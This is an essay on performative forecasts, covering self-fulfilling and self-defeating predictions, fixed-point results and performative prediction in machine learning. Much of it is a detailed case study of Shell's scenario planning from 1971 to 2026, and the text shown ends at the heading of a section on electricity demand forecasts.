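# Forecasts that change the outcomes they describe: lessons for AI from energy scenarios, climate scenarios and central banks

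## How a forecast can change what it forecasts

A forecast about human affairs can change its own outcome, because people read it and act on it. Suppose a navigation service predicts, as a concert ends, that a side road will be the fastest way home. So many drivers take the side road that it jams, and the prediction fails. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste et al., 2026) uses this as a guiding example in its survey of a young branch of machine learning, though economists and sociologists had worried about the same problem for most of a century. The effect matters most where the publisher has authority and the readers control money or law. Energy agencies, climate scientists and central banks (which publish guidance on their own future interest rates) all write for such readers. AI trajectory documents are also written for them. These are published accounts,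 usually dated step by step, of how AI and its effects may develop over the coming years.

### Forecasts, scenarios, pathways and baselines

A *forecast* is a statement of what its author expects to happen, with or without a probability. A *scenario* is a coherent account of one possible future, which its author does not claim to expect. A *normative pathway* is a scenario built backwards from a goal to show what reaching it would require. A *baseline* is the scenario an author compares the others with, usually one without new policy.

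Suppose an energy ministry publishes four figures for national electricity demand in 2040. Its forecast is the rise it expects, 20 percent. Its scenario is a rise of 45 percent in a country of electric cars and electric heating. Its normative pathway is the 70 percent rise that a carbon-free economy would need. Its baseline is a rise of 15 percent if parliament passes no further energy laws. The ministry may be quite sure that parliament will pass more laws, and so not expect the baseline to come true, but it publishes the figure because nobody can measure the effect of a proposed law without a baseline.

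Readers easily confuse these four, partly because all of them appear on the page as lines climbing from the present to 2040 on the same axes. The conditions are in the text, and they are lost when a newspaper or a speechwriter quotes only the number. Some readers also have to choose a single number. An engineer sizing a substation can enter only one figure for demand, so if the ministry offers three scenarios without choosing between them, the engineer will use the middle one. Labels like "business as usual" add to the confusion, since most people take the phrase to mean what will happen.

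Mertens (2024), in *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine*, argues that a diagnosis or prognosis starts to work as a prediction once somebody relies on it as one. Sometimes neither the speaker nor the hearer realises it is a prediction. A baseline's influence likewise depends on how readers use it, whatever its author meant.

A *performative forecast* is one whose publication changes the outcome it describes. The adjective comes from the philosophy of language. Kehrenberg and colleagues explain that a performative utterance is a sentence, such as "I apologize", that carries out an act by being spoken. A performative forecast is *self-fulfilling* if it moves the outcome towards the published figure and *self-defeating* if it moves the outcome away. Both effects are measured against the *counterfactual*, which is what would have happened if the author had not published the forecast. A forecast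 can fit either term without turning out exactly right or entirely wrong.

### How publication acts

Forecasts change outcomes most directly through money. If a bank's model predicts that a loan applicant is likely to default, the bank charges a higher interest rate to cover the risk, and the higher rate makes default more likely. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) begins with this case. Optimistic forecasts can also help fulfill themselves. The effect can last if investors build what was forecast, or it can last only as long as money keeps arriving. *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies* (Biggs, 2011) gives an example of the temporary kind. After the First World War, Charles Ponzi promised investors in Boston 50 percent in 45 days from trading international postal coupons, a trade he never attempted. He paid early investors their returns out of later investors' deposits,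 which drew in more people and kept the promise going until new deposits stopped.

Public bodies also act on forecasts, often to prevent what they predict. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) describes hospitals that use a model to predict which patients will soon be readmitted, and then give those patients preventive care. If the care works, the prediction turns out to be wrong because the hospital acted on it.

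A reader may also act on a forecast without believing it, because she expects other readers to act on it. A depositor who knows that her bank is sound still has reason to withdraw her savings on hearing a rumour if she expects everyone else to withdraw theirs. People can coordinate in this way without anyone being mistaken. British drivers keep left because they expect one another to, and Biggs remarks that they understand this, since they switch sides in France. A published date or quantity can likewise coordinate firms that have to invest in step, such as a manufacturer and its suppliers.

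The hardest channel to observe is a narrowing of the options people consider. In Mertens's example, tests predict a poor outcome for a coma patient, doctors withdraw life support because of the prediction, and the patient dies. Perhaps the patient would have died anyway. Mertens calls a prophecy *transformative* if it changed the outcome and *operative* if it changed only how the outcome came about, and argues that people can seldom tell afterward which kind it was. A set of scenarios can affect a planning department similarly. A future that appears in none of them may get no study and no budget, and years later nobody can say what it would have cost.

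### From Morgenstern to the fixed point

In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that any economic forecast with authority and reach would set off economic activity that changed the outcome it predicted. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner recount his argument in their survey *Performative Prediction* (2023). Morgenstern concluded that economic theory and statistics could not, on their own, produce valid forecasts, and he thought all predictions about society faced the same difficulty. Correcting the forecast for the reaction doesn't seem to help, because readers will react to the corrected forecast too.

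Twenty years later, the sociologist Robert Merton named one half of the phenomenon in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948). He tells a parable about a bank that is flourishing in 1932 when a rumour of insolvency spreads. Depositors rush to withdraw their savings, which ruins a bank that would otherwise have survived for years. By contrast, he observes, predictions of the return of Halley's comet do not influence its orbit. His definition was narrower than current usage because he required the belief to be false at the start and to become true through the behaviour it provoked. He also saw that the pattern lasts because the prophet can cite the course of events as proof of having been right all along, and he called the result a "reign of error". He discussed the opposite case, the "suicidal prophecy", in a footnote.

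In 1954, Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani replied to Morgenstern with a paper about prices, and Herbert Simon replied with one about elections, where a published poll may draw voters to the leader (a bandwagon effect) or to the candidate who is behind (an underdog effect). All three argued that a correct public forecast can exist even when people react to it, as long as their reaction is continuous, meaning that a small change in the forecast never makes the outcome jump.

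The proof starts from the fact that a candidate's share of the vote lies between 0 and 100 percent. If the pollster publishes 0, the real share cannot be below the forecast, and if she publishes 100, it cannot be above. Since the result never jumps as the published figure rises gradually from 0 to 100, the two must be equal at some point. If the pollster publishes that figure, it comes true once voters have reacted to it, which makes it a *fixed-point forecast*. By Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, the conclusion also holds for forecasts of many quantities at once.

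This answers the claim of impossibility, but it leaves out most of what a working forecaster would want. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) notes that the 1954 papers proved that such a forecast exists without addressing how to find it efficiently. The pollster would need to know how voters would respond to figures she has never published. There may be several fixed points, and the proof gives no reason to prefer one. Readers often change their behavior only when a forecast crosses a threshold, which breaks the proof's assumption of continuity. The proof also doesn't show that the outcome at a fixed point is desirable.

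### A worked example

Suppose that investors are about to build some quantity of a new kind of power plant. Left alone they will build 60 gigawatts, although at present they expect the total to be 45. An agency then publishes a forecast *f*, and

outcome = 60 + *b*(*f* − 45).

The term in brackets is the surprise, the difference between the forecast and what readers already expected. The number *b* is the total strength of the reaction across all channels. It is positive if a high forecast encourages investors to join in and negative if it makes them fear a glut and hold back.

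If *b* = 0.5 and the agency publishes 60, which would have been accurate had it not been published, the outcome is 67.5. When the agency revises its forecast to 67.5, investors react to the new figure and the outcome rises again. Each revision halves the remaining distance to 75, where the process settles. With *b* = −0.5, publishing 60 gives 52.5, and the revisions alternate above and below 55, getting closer each time. In general, the fixed point is (60 − 45*b*)/(1 − *b*), and each round multiplies the distance from it by *b*.

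| *b* | Successive forecasts, starting from 60 | Fixed point |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60, 60, 60, 60 … | 60 |
| 0.5 | 60, 67.5, 71.25, 73.1 … | 75 |
| −0.5 | 60, 52.5, 56.25, 54.4 … | 55 |
| −1 | 60, 45, 60, 45 … | 52.5, never reached |
| 1 | 60, 75, 90, 105 … | none |
| 1.5 | 60, 82.5, 116.25, 166.9 … | 15, and revision moves away from it |

In the row for *b* = 0.5, an agency that publishes 75 will be exactly right, but its forecast will also have added 15 gigawatts to the outcome, a quarter of what investors would have built without it. So an agency's good record doesn't show that its forecasts had no effect. The only figure the agency can publish without changing the outcome is 45, which investors already expect, and that forecast would miss by 15 gigawatts.

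Repeated revisions settle on one forecast only when *b* lies between −1 and 1. At −1 the forecast alternates between 60 and 45 forever. There is no fixed point when *b* is 1, even though the reaction is smooth. The 1954 proof still holds, because it applies only to outcomes confined to some range, like a share of the vote. If the country has room for only 100 gigawatts, the revisions rise to 100 and stop there, which makes 100 the fixed point.

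Forecasts can fail in a different way when the outcome jumps as the forecast crosses a threshold. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, repeat an example from the 2020 paper in which the outcome is 0 if the forecast exceeds one half, and 1 otherwise. No single forecast can be right, and a forecaster who keeps revising alternates between 0 and 1 forever. Such jumps also occur in practice. Public schools often give extra help to pupils whose predicted chance of graduating falls below a cutoff, and researchers found that in Wisconsin the actual chance of graduating jumps at the cutoff.

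There can be several fixed points when people's reaction to a forecast is nonlinear. Suppose investors ignore modest forecasts but invest heavily once the figure passes a certain level. Then a low forecast and a high one may each come true if published, usually with a third fixed point between them that revisions move away from. Similarly, if depositors trust an announcement about Merton's bank, either "the bank is sound" or "the bank is failing" would prove correct. When more than one forecast would come true, the publisher selects the outcome by choosing which to publish, intentionally or not.

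For simplicity, the example resets after each round, so investors always start by expecting 45 and would always build 60 if left alone. Real investors remember last year's forecast, and the plants they built because of it still exist.

### Performative prediction

Perdomo and colleagues introduced the problem to machine learning in 2020 as *performative prediction*. Ordinary machine learning assumes that data come from a fixed source. In their framework, the data depend on the model, and D(θ) is the distribution that results when people act on the output of a model with parameters θ. A model is *stable* if no other model would do better on the data resulting from its use, so retraining on those data would not change it. It is *optimal* if it has the lowest error when each model is tested on the data it would itself produce.

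Their main theorem is about retraining, the machine-learning counterpart of the agency's revisions. Retraining settles on a single stable model if εβ/γ is below 1. Here ε measures how far the data shift when the model changes, β measures how much a shift in the data changes the slope of the error function, and γ measures how sharply that function curves. In the power plant example, with squared error, εβ/γ equals the absolute value of *b*.

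Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues proved in *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) that above that line, finding even an approximately stable model quickly becomes as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in a general game, for which no fast method is known. The difficulty arises with many linked figures, since a single figure with a smooth reaction is easy to find by trial. Farina and Perdomo avoided the problem by letting the forecaster draw at random from several models. Such a mixture can be stable however people react, even if their reactions jump, but the forecaster has to try models out in public. In *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026), they drastically reduced the number of trials, to roughly the number of parameters times the logarithm of the precision required. They have in mind organisations like a social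 media platform that can release a new model a few dozen times a year. An annual outlook describing a date twenty years away allows far fewer trials.

A stable forecast is not always the most accurate one available. Perdomo and colleagues illustrate this with a coin whose bias depends partly on the forecast. Suppose the chance of heads is 70 percent when the forecast is 50 percent, and rises by a fifth of a point for every point the forecast rises above 50. A forecast of 75 percent is then stable, because it makes the coin land heads 75 percent of the time. Yet a forecast of 83 percent has a slightly lower average squared error (0.183 against 0.188), even though the coin then lands heads only about 77 percent of the time. The higher forecast overstates the chance of heads, but it also makes the coin more lopsided and therefore easier to predict.

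A forecaster can reduce error by understanding present conditions better, which Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call *learning*, or by pushing the world into a condition that is easier to forecast, which they call *steering*. Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) stressed in *Outside the Echo Chamber* that stable models can be far from optimal, and Perdomo constructed an extreme case in which an event's probability is one percentage point above the forecast for forecasts up to 50 percent, and one point below it for anything higher. A forecaster who picks at random between 50 percent and slightly more is right on average and passes an exacting set of calibration tests, but she also has the worst squared error possible, about 0.25. If she had announced 0 percent, the event would have happened one time in a hundred and her error would have been 0.01, the same as if she had announced 100 percent. This is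 a problem for designers of scoring rules, the formulas that reward forecasters for accuracy, because the forecaster who earns the highest score here does so by making the outcome nearly certain.

A forecast can also become more accurate while its use harms people. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical hospital that reserves palliative radiotherapy for the cancer patients whom a model expects to live longest. Fast-growing tumours shorten survival, so the model directs treatment away from patients who have them, even though these tumours respond better to radiation. The hospital therefore withholds treatment from the people it would have helped, they die sooner, and the model separates long survivors from short ones better than before. The paper also proves, for a simplified setting,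 that a model which is well calibrated both before and after doctors start using it has changed nothing, and so was useless for deciding on treatment. The hospital readmission model is the reverse case, where repeated failed predictions may be a sign that patients are doing better.

People disagree about what forecasters should do when a forecast can affect its own outcome. Fybish and Susnjak report two positions set out by the scholar Donal Khosrowi. One is that this influence can be good, and the other is that the forecaster should model the reaction to the forecast and correct for it. Khosrowi finds neither satisfactory, because the first lets the forecaster's values into the forecast, which makes it less credible, and the second may lose benefits that the influence could have brought.

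These results apply only partly to published outlooks. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner point out that machine learning makes many individual predictions, each affecting one person, whereas the economists of the 1950s considered a central forecast about the whole economy. A lender can observe thousands of loans and estimate how borrowers react, but a national energy forecaster can observe only one country's reaction, and only once. The distinction between stability and optimality and the warning about steering still apply, but the guarantees of convergence mostly don't.

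### Testing whether a forecast had an effect

In practice, it is hard to tell a forecast that caused an outcome from one that only predicted it correctly. By Biggs's definition, a self-fulfilling prophecy involves this confusion, because at least some of the people involved believe that their expectation followed reality when it actually created it. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang, 2022) describes the same problem in statistical terms. A forecaster computes the forecast from the same facts that drive the outcome, so the two would move together even if nobody read the forecast. Four tests help to distinguish forecasts that cause outcomes from those that only predict them.

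The most basic evidence that a forecast changed an outcome is a decision that can be traced to it. Somebody with the power to affect the outcome must have relied on the forecast and acted differently because of it. Mertens lists conditions that can be checked one at a time: people found the prediction credible, they used it, the outcome was sensitive to that use, and the outcome then came about. A citation in a planning document helps establish the first two, though people also cite forecasts to support decisions they have already made. Biggs raises this doubt about Merton's main example. Merton held that white Americans denied Black Americans a decent education because they believed them less able, but Biggs suspects that the belief was more of a rationalisation for hatred and fear. An investigator therefore has to show that a different forecast, with everything else unchanged, would have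 led to a different decision.

Timing is easier to check. The decision has to come after publication and before the outcome, with a delay that suits the channel. Traders can respond within minutes, but a power station takes years to build, so a surge of new plants in the month after a forecast must have had another cause. Conditions before the forecast also matter. Biggs considers the evidence from schools in Michigan convincing because researchers there allowed for pupils' earlier results when using teachers' expectations to explain later ones.

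Documents and dates can establish that people used a forecast, but finding out whether the outcome would have been different without it requires a comparison group. An experiment provides the cleanest one. In a study published in 1968, Robert Rosenthal and Lenore Jacobson picked pupils at random, told their teachers that these children had unusual potential, and compared them with their classmates at the end of the year. Nobody can run such an experiment on a forecast that everyone sees at once. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues show that the effect of a prediction can sometimes still be estimated from ordinary records, for instance if the predictions contain some randomness, or if they come in steps, so that nearly identical cases receive different predictions. The nearest equivalents for a public forecast might be an error in the published figures, or two similar regions whose planners relied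 on different outlooks. Occasionally, past events provide a comparison. Merton answered the claim that unions excluded Black workers for being strikebreakers by pointing to industries where unions had since admitted them and Black strikebreaking had virtually disappeared.

Finally, something other than the forecast may explain the outcome, such as falling costs, a war or a change in the law, or the forecaster may have been right without influencing it. Biggs reports that economic historians who study bank panics first ask how many of the failures they could have predicted from the banks' earlier finances and from outside shocks. They then treat self-fulfilling panic as a possible explanation for the rest. These remaining failures are weak evidence of such panic, because they also include any caused by factors the historians didn't measure.

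## Shell's scenarios, from private planning tool to public document

The oil company Royal Dutch Shell has written scenarios for its own managers since about 1970 and has published versions of them since 1992. In the early years, nearly everyone who read them worked for Shell. The scenarios could still affect the future of oil, but only through how Shell spent its money or what it told governments in private. The first question is therefore whether the scenarios changed any of the managers' decisions.

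### How the method worked

In the 1960s Shell planned with a computer system called the Unified Planning Machinery, which projected every stage of the business six years ahead. Oil projects tie up money for much longer than that. When Shell's planners looked further, to 1985 and 2000, they concluded that demand could not keep growing as it had, and that power in the oil market would pass from buyers to sellers. The system extended past trends, so it couldn't represent such a break. Shell therefore turned to scenarios, under Ted Newland, who had been studying the long term for the company since 1965, and Pierre Wack, an economist from its French subsidiary. *Living in the Futures* (Wilkinson and Kupers, 2013), written by a former member of Shell's scenario team and a former Shell executive, dates the first formal round to November 1971.

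In *Scenarios*, the first of two articles for the *Harvard Business Review*, Wack (1985) explained the method. The planner begins by separating what is already determined from what is uncertain. If heavy monsoon rain falls on the upper Ganges, Wack wrote, something extraordinary will happen at the foot of the Himalayas within two days and at Benares several days later. This is predictable because the rain has already fallen. Planners should look for events in their own business that have already happened but whose consequences haven't yet arrived.

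Shell skipped most of this work in its first attempts. In France, Wack's team combined two obvious uncertainties, the supply of natural gas and the government's oil policy, into four scenarios that did not help anyone make decisions. The company-wide set of 1971 had the same fault. Its four scenarios were a future without surprises, one in which the producing countries tripled their tax on oil, one with slow economic growth, and one with more coal and nuclear power. The numbers were reasonable, but top managers could not see what to do with them. They regularly bet millions on drilling, but they could use geology to judge those bets, and the scenarios gave them no similar basis for a decision.

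The planners then studied the oil-producing countries one by one, asking what each government would want. Iran's reserves would soon shrink relative to its output, so it would do better to raise prices than to pump more. Saudi Arabia had plenty of oil, but producing it as fast as the oil companies wished would bring in more money than the country could usefully spend. According to Wack, no exporter had both ample reserves and enough use for the money. The West was therefore counting on extra oil that no government had a reason to supply. A large price rise now looked inevitable, though its date and size remained uncertain.

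In September 1972 the planners presented two families of stories. In the A family, supply ran short around 1975, and the stories differed in whether markets, governments or nobody dealt with the shortage. In the B family, there was enough oil. The planners wrote it mainly to show managers how much they would have to believe to carry on as before. One B story needed three miracles. First, explorers had to find enough oil in every region at once, although Shell's own staff put the chance at 30 percent for each region. If there were five independent regions, the chance of succeeding in all of them would be about one in 400. Second, the producing countries had to run down their reserves to suit their customers. Third, the world had to avoid any war, accident or unexpected peak in demand, because there was no spare capacity anywhere.

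Wack came to think that the document mattered much less than managers' picture of the world, which it was supposed to change. Newland put this aim more bluntly: "You are trying to manipulate people into being open-minded." For the 1973 round, Wack's team added two "phantom" scenarios, in which the disruption came five or fifteen years late. A new plant took roughly five years to bring into service and fifteen to pay off, so managers could use these scenarios to work out how much they would regret having prepared too early.

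The planners required only that each scenario be plausible. They attached no probabilities to the scenarios and avoided saying what ought to happen. Wilkinson and Kupers report that managers given sets of three, which were common by the mid-1970s, were tempted to take the middle scenario as a best guess. From 1989, Shell usually wrote two scenarios instead.

### The 1973 oil shock

In October 1973 Arab producers imposed an oil embargo on Western countries over American support for Israel in the Yom Kippur War, and the price of oil roughly quadrupled. The usual account is that Shell was ready. Its head of scenarios later told EarthSky that the scenarios had helped the company understand the price problems in advance and make good decisions.

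The planners correctly judged the direction of oil prices and the motives of the producing governments, but they underestimated the size of the price rise. In *A History of Energy and Societal Scenarios for a World in Transition*, Jefferson (2022), who became Shell's chief economist in January 1974, reviewed the prices in the scenario books. A paper from January 1971 had no price above $2.75 a barrel for 1975, and in the most extreme scenario of January 1973, "Energy Crisis", oil reached only $6.15. The actual price rose to about $11. In May 1973 the planners also issued a 38-page warning of a threat to the industrial economies, but it was built on a single scenario whose central assumption they called extreme. Wack's and Jefferson's recollections differ on when the scenarios first used the image of "the rapids", a stretch of violent water that the company had to get through. Wack put it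 at the centre of the 1973 scenarios, while Jefferson says that a colleague, Gareth Price, coined the term and that it entered the scenario books in October 1974, a year after the embargo.

Shell's rivals also had warnings that oil supply could be restricted. A BP study in the late 1960s predicted that action by OPEC, the exporting countries' organisation, would limit supply. In early 1972 the Saudi oil minister said publicly that his country might do better to leave its oil in the ground.

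Wack's own account gives the scenarios less influence over what Shell did than the legend does. He wrote that in the months after the 1972 presentations, no more than a third of the company's critical decision centres were really acting on them. He thought the 1973 round worked much better, and credited it with further decentralisation and with preparations for a deeper recession than Shell would otherwise have expected. But he also said that the embargo convinced any managers who still had doubts, which makes it hard to separate the effect of the scenarios from that of the embargo.

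*Scenario Planning, Cognition, and Strategic Investment Decisions in a Turbulent Environment* (Vecchiato, 2019) repeats the legend that scenarios prepared Shell for the crisis, and mentions that the company had already started to diversify, with a large gas plant that opened in Brunei in 1972. But that plant must have been under construction before the first formal round of scenarios, so the scenarios can't have prompted it. Wilkinson and Kupers interviewed almost every surviving veteran of the scenario team and had good reason to be generous, yet they found "no solid examples" of Shell anticipating events better than other companies.

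The decision most clearly linked to the scenarios was Shell's 1973 purchase of half of Gulf General Atomics, which was developing a gas-cooled reactor. One of the 1971 scenarios had described a world with far more coal and nuclear power. Shell came to regret the purchase, and in 1981 it sold its share back after concluding that nobody could build the reactor profitably. Jimmy Davidson, who ran Shell's planning at the time, recalled that the work of Newland's group had "resulted directly" in the company's coal and nuclear investments. The order of events fits his account, and he had little reason to claim credit falsely for an investment that failed.

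Jefferson's own examples suggest the opposite. He says the scenario team mostly reduced enthusiasm for new investment. In the mid-1970s he persuaded Shell's chemicals planners that an apparent recovery was only customers restocking, and in 1981 he used a scenario called "Hard Times" to argue successfully against expanding refineries. These decisions were specific and sensible, but the only source for them is Jefferson himself, who gave the advice. He also calls Wack and Newland incorrigible optimists who were slow to see the risk of upheaval in Iran and the fall in oil prices that would follow.

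It isn't clear whether the scenarios gained influence later. Schoemaker and Phadnis (2026), in *How to Make Scenario Planning Stick*, think they did, because senior leaders came to treat them as their own. Wilkinson and Kupers say that top management largely ignored the scenarios in the 1980s, and that Shell came close to shutting down the scenario operation at least three times.

### Shell in Russia

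Vecchiato's study is the most careful attempt to connect scenarios with investments. It follows Shell's ventures in Russia from 1994 to 2016, using company documents, press reports and 26 interviews conducted between 2002 and 2010 with managers, planners and outside experts. The main venture was Sakhalin II, two fields off an island north of Japan, one mostly oil and the other mostly gas. Shell signed a contract for it with Boris Yeltsin's government in 1994 and developed the oil first.

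By 2002 Shell had two new global scenarios. In "Prism", oil remained the world's main fuel for another two decades. In "Business Class", gas gradually overtook it, and the winners were companies that owned pipelines and plants for liquefied natural gas (LNG). This is gas cooled to a liquid so that ships can carry it. Separate scenarios for Russia described a Putin government as friendly to foreign investors as Yeltsin's, and one that wanted control of the country's oil and gas. Managers increasingly expected gas to grow in importance and Putin to intervene in the industry. In 2003 they asked the Russian government for a letter promising to honour the contract. Once they had it, they began developing the gas field and building a pipeline down the length of the island and an LNG plant. The project was expected to cost $10 billion and was the largest in Shell's history.

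The scenarios left out most of what happened next. None of them included the Russian state taking full control of the gas company Gazprom and giving it a monopoly on gas exports, the arrest of the oil magnate Mikhail Khodorkovsky, the doubling of the project's cost to $20 billion, or the suspension of its environmental licences in September 2006. Three months later, Shell and its Japanese partners sold Gazprom a controlling stake for $7.45 billion, and Shell's share fell from 55 percent to 27.5 percent.

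Vecchiato argues that this was foresight, though many analysts at the time called it a capitulation. Because Shell's managers already saw the plant as the prize and the Russian state as the main obstacle, they quickly understood that finishing the plant mattered more than controlling it. Gas exports began in 2009. ExxonMobil, which ran the neighbouring Sakhalin I project, chose to fight Gazprom over that project's gas and was still bargaining in late 2017.

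The comparison with ExxonMobil is the nearest thing to a control group in the literature on Shell's scenarios, but the two companies differed in much besides their planning methods. A company also has good reason to settle when a government suspends its licences and threatens criminal charges, whether or not its managers have read any scenarios. The scenarios came in opposite pairs, so one of each pair was bound to look prescient, and that leaves the managers' choice of the right one to be explained. Vecchiato's account attributes it largely to events, such as strong early sales of gas and Khodorkovsky's arrest. The scenarios may have helped managers see sooner what those events meant, which would be useful, but interviews with the people involved can't easily establish that.

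The method could also strengthen a mistaken belief. One senior manager told Vecchiato that in the early 1990s the scenarios had made Shell more confident that the liberalisation of Russia was irreversible. In 2004 another executive cited Shell's scenarios in suggesting that gas could overtake oil as the world's leading fuel by 2025, but it did not. Vecchiato accepts that managers who draw the wrong lesson from scenarios may become less able to adapt, and that one company's history is not conclusive evidence. His account stops before 2022, when Russia invaded Ukraine and Shell announced that it would leave Sakhalin II.

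Shell's belief in gas may have been slightly self-fulfilling, because a company that large helps build the market it expects. Its investments in gas included about $50 billion for the producer BG Group, and it became the world's leading producer of LNG.

### An answer to OPEC and the Club of Rome

Shell's planners wanted to influence people outside the company almost from the start. In late 1971 the chairman of Shell's British parent company discussed some of the first scenarios with the prime minister, Edward Heath. After the September 1972 presentation, management decided to informally warn the governments of the main oil-consuming countries. Wack's team concluded from these talks that governments would react only after the event, and Wack added that the team had not yet learned how to change the way governments saw the world. Interest grew after the oil crisis began. When Jefferson and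 a colleague visited the US Federal Energy Agency in March 1975, officials gathered nearly 250 people within about four hours to hear them speak.

*Ghost in a Shell* (Andersson, 2021) makes this outward purpose central. The historian Jenny Andersson worked through Wack's papers in Oxford and concluded that Shell used scenarios to answer two challenges to the oil business. One came from OPEC, which argued that oil was limited, that producing countries should control it, and that its price should reflect the day it would run out. The other came from the Club of Rome, an international group of scientists and industrialists whose 1972 report *The Limits to Growth* used a computer model to argue that economic growth would run up against finite resources and pollution. Both arguments gave governments reasons to regulate oil companies. In Andersson's reading, Shell's planners replied with stories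 of a future without such limits, in which markets and innovation kept growth going and multinational companies looked after the common good. The stories typically contrasted a harmonious world of free trade, such as the "Belle Epoque", with a grim one run by governments.

Andersson calls the scenarios "performative devices", meaning that Shell used them to persuade its managers, Western governments, the public and the oil-producing countries that certain ways of acting were right. Shell's planners were often open about this in the documents she cites. They looked for divisions within OPEC between countries that could afford to hold back oil and countries that needed the income, and they recommended exploring in Africa. In a 1979 paper, they considered how to calm opposition to large industrial projects by involving local people early in the planning, even where those people might find the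 company manipulative.

This is good evidence of what the planners intended but much weaker evidence of the scenarios' effects, since Andersson does not trace a law or a foreign investment to them. Some of the record also fits her thesis poorly. Jefferson reports that the planners expected world oil production to start falling early in the twenty-first century, and that their October 1974 book described solar energy as a vast, barely used resource. Andersson also describes a rift in the 1980s, when the scenario writers thought the age of cheap fossil fuels was ending and management did not. Some of the most striking statements she cites about a world without limits come from the Global Business Network, a consultancy that Wack and two colleagues founded in 1988, not from Shell. The planners seem to have believed that economies could outgrow their resource limits, which does not mean they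 thought oil was unlimited.

Andersson also disputes the claim, made in an official history by historians Shell paid, that scenarios helped make the company environmentally responsible. She found almost nothing about carbon dioxide in the scenario archive from before the late 1980s. DeSmog's *Lost Decade* (2023) has since reported documents from the 1970s and early 1980s indicating that Shell knew more about the greenhouse effect than it publicly admitted. If climate change was missing from the scenarios that taught managers to think about the future, the omission may have mattered as much as anything in them, though nobody can now measure its effect.

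### Mont Fleur

In South Africa, people used the method openly to change the country's future. In 1991 and 1992, as apartheid was ending, 22 South Africans from politics, business, universities and the unions met at the Mont Fleur conference centre near Stellenbosch to write scenarios for the next ten years. Adam Kahane, from Shell's scenario team, led the discussions, and the group wrote four stories. In "Ostrich", the white government avoids a real settlement. In "Lame Duck", a long transition leaves a government too weak to decide anything. In "Icarus", a popular new government spends far beyond its means and the economy crashes. In "Flight of the Flamingos", everyone's fortunes improve slowly and together. The group then took the stories to political parties and companies, and published them as a newspaper supplement.

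Its members hoped that the first three stories would be self-defeating once published, and the fourth self-fulfilling. Wilkinson and Kupers say the exercise helped focus both the African National Congress (ANC) and the government of F. W. de Klerk on economic development. In a video on Shell's website, Koosum Kalyan, chair of the Thabo Mbeki Foundation, recalls that trade unions began using scenario planning soon afterwards, and that it let South Africans think about the future "from the same premise".

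Some of the later history is consistent with the scenarios having influenced the ANC. The party governed with cautious budgets after it won the 1994 election, and Trevor Manuel, who had taken part at Mont Fleur, became finance minister in 1996. But the government had inherited heavy debts, lenders and businesses were pressing it to spend carefully, and the collapse of the Soviet Union had made central planning look much less attractive. Manuel might have reached the same view without hearing of Icarus. Showing that the scenarios made a difference would require records of the ANC's economic debates in which they changed a position, and the usual testimony, from Shell and people close to the exercise, doesn't provide that evidence. Kalyan's more modest claim, that the exercise gave opponents a common way of talking, is easier to believe.

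Shell (2013), a commemorative book, presents Singapore's government and the United Nations' scenarios for AIDS in Africa as further examples of Shell's influence outside the company. In the same video, a former head of Singapore's civil service credits Shell with helping his government adopt the method. This is decent evidence that the method spread, but it doesn't show whether any particular scenario changed what happened.

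### The public scenarios

Shell says it publishes some of its scenario work to help governments, academics and businesses think about long-term challenges. According to Wilkinson and Kupers, the scenarios also helped Shell commercially by giving it access to governments and to the owners of oil and gas. Shell's team wrote special scenarios for state oil companies in Brunei, Kuwait, Nigeria and Oman. The company also delayed the public versions of its scenarios until it had had time to profit from the full ones.

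Unlike Wack's scenarios, some of Shell's recent ones are normative pathways. "Sky", which Shell published in 2018, worked backwards from the Paris Agreement's goal of keeping warming well below 2°C. Emissions from energy reached net zero in 2070, with the help of some 10,000 large plants for capturing and storing carbon dioxide. Part of that capacity was for carbon removal, which takes carbon dioxide out of the air and stores it, for example by burning crops for energy and burying the carbon. Shell's chief executive at the time, Ben van Beurden, said that limiting warming to 1.5°C would also take new forest on the scale of another Brazil. Assumptions like these, which climate modellers had made before Shell did, allow for more oil and gas use in the meantime.

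Shell's *The 2026 Energy Security Scenarios* (2026) keeps the three stories from the 2025 edition. In "Archipelagos", countries put their own security first. In "Surge", artificial intelligence speeds up economic growth and raises demand for electricity. "Horizon" is a normative pathway to 1.5°C. For 2026 Shell revised Archipelagos, with slower growth and less support for new low-carbon technologies, and its warming by 2100 rose from 2.2°C to 2.5°C. In all three, carbon capture and storage becomes an industry handling billions of tonnes a year, and Shell calls large-scale removal crucial for reaching net zero before 2100. Shell describes Horizon as technically possible but "not necessarily plausible", although plausibility was the one thing Newland and Wack had insisted on.

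In a long legal notice accompanying the scenarios, Shell says that they are not forecasts, nor its strategy or business plan, and that investors should not rely on them when deciding whether to buy its shares. Elsewhere on its website, Shell adds that they are not even expectations of what will probably happen. Yet the key messages of the 2026 edition include the claims that emissions from energy will "likely" peak within a decade and that net zero is also likely, though its date is uncertain. These are forecasts by any ordinary definition. The notice may protect Shell from shareholders who lose money, but it does little to help an official who reads only the key messages.

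People dispute whether Shell informs governments or lobbies them by publishing scenarios, and the same publication can do both. In the foreword to *Signals & Signposts*, a 2011 update to its scenarios, Shell said that its published scenarios had influenced its own strategy, and also that natural gas "must make a growing contribution". Shell sells gas, so it has an obvious interest in that opinion. But it has also published scenarios in which the world misses its climate goals, and it admits that Horizon would be extremely hard to achieve. A company that only wanted to reassure people would probably have left that out.

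Any bias is more likely to lie in what the scenarios have in common. Readers who can't choose between three scenarios tend to trust whatever appears in all of them, and in all three of the 2026 scenarios the world's LNG trade grows to about 550 million tonnes a year by 2030. That figure may be sound, since companies are already building many of the plants and much of the growth is therefore determined in Wack's sense. But a ministry that used it to plan import terminals would be relying on the world's leading producer of LNG for its estimate of world LNG demand.

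## Electricity demand forecasts and the power plants built on them

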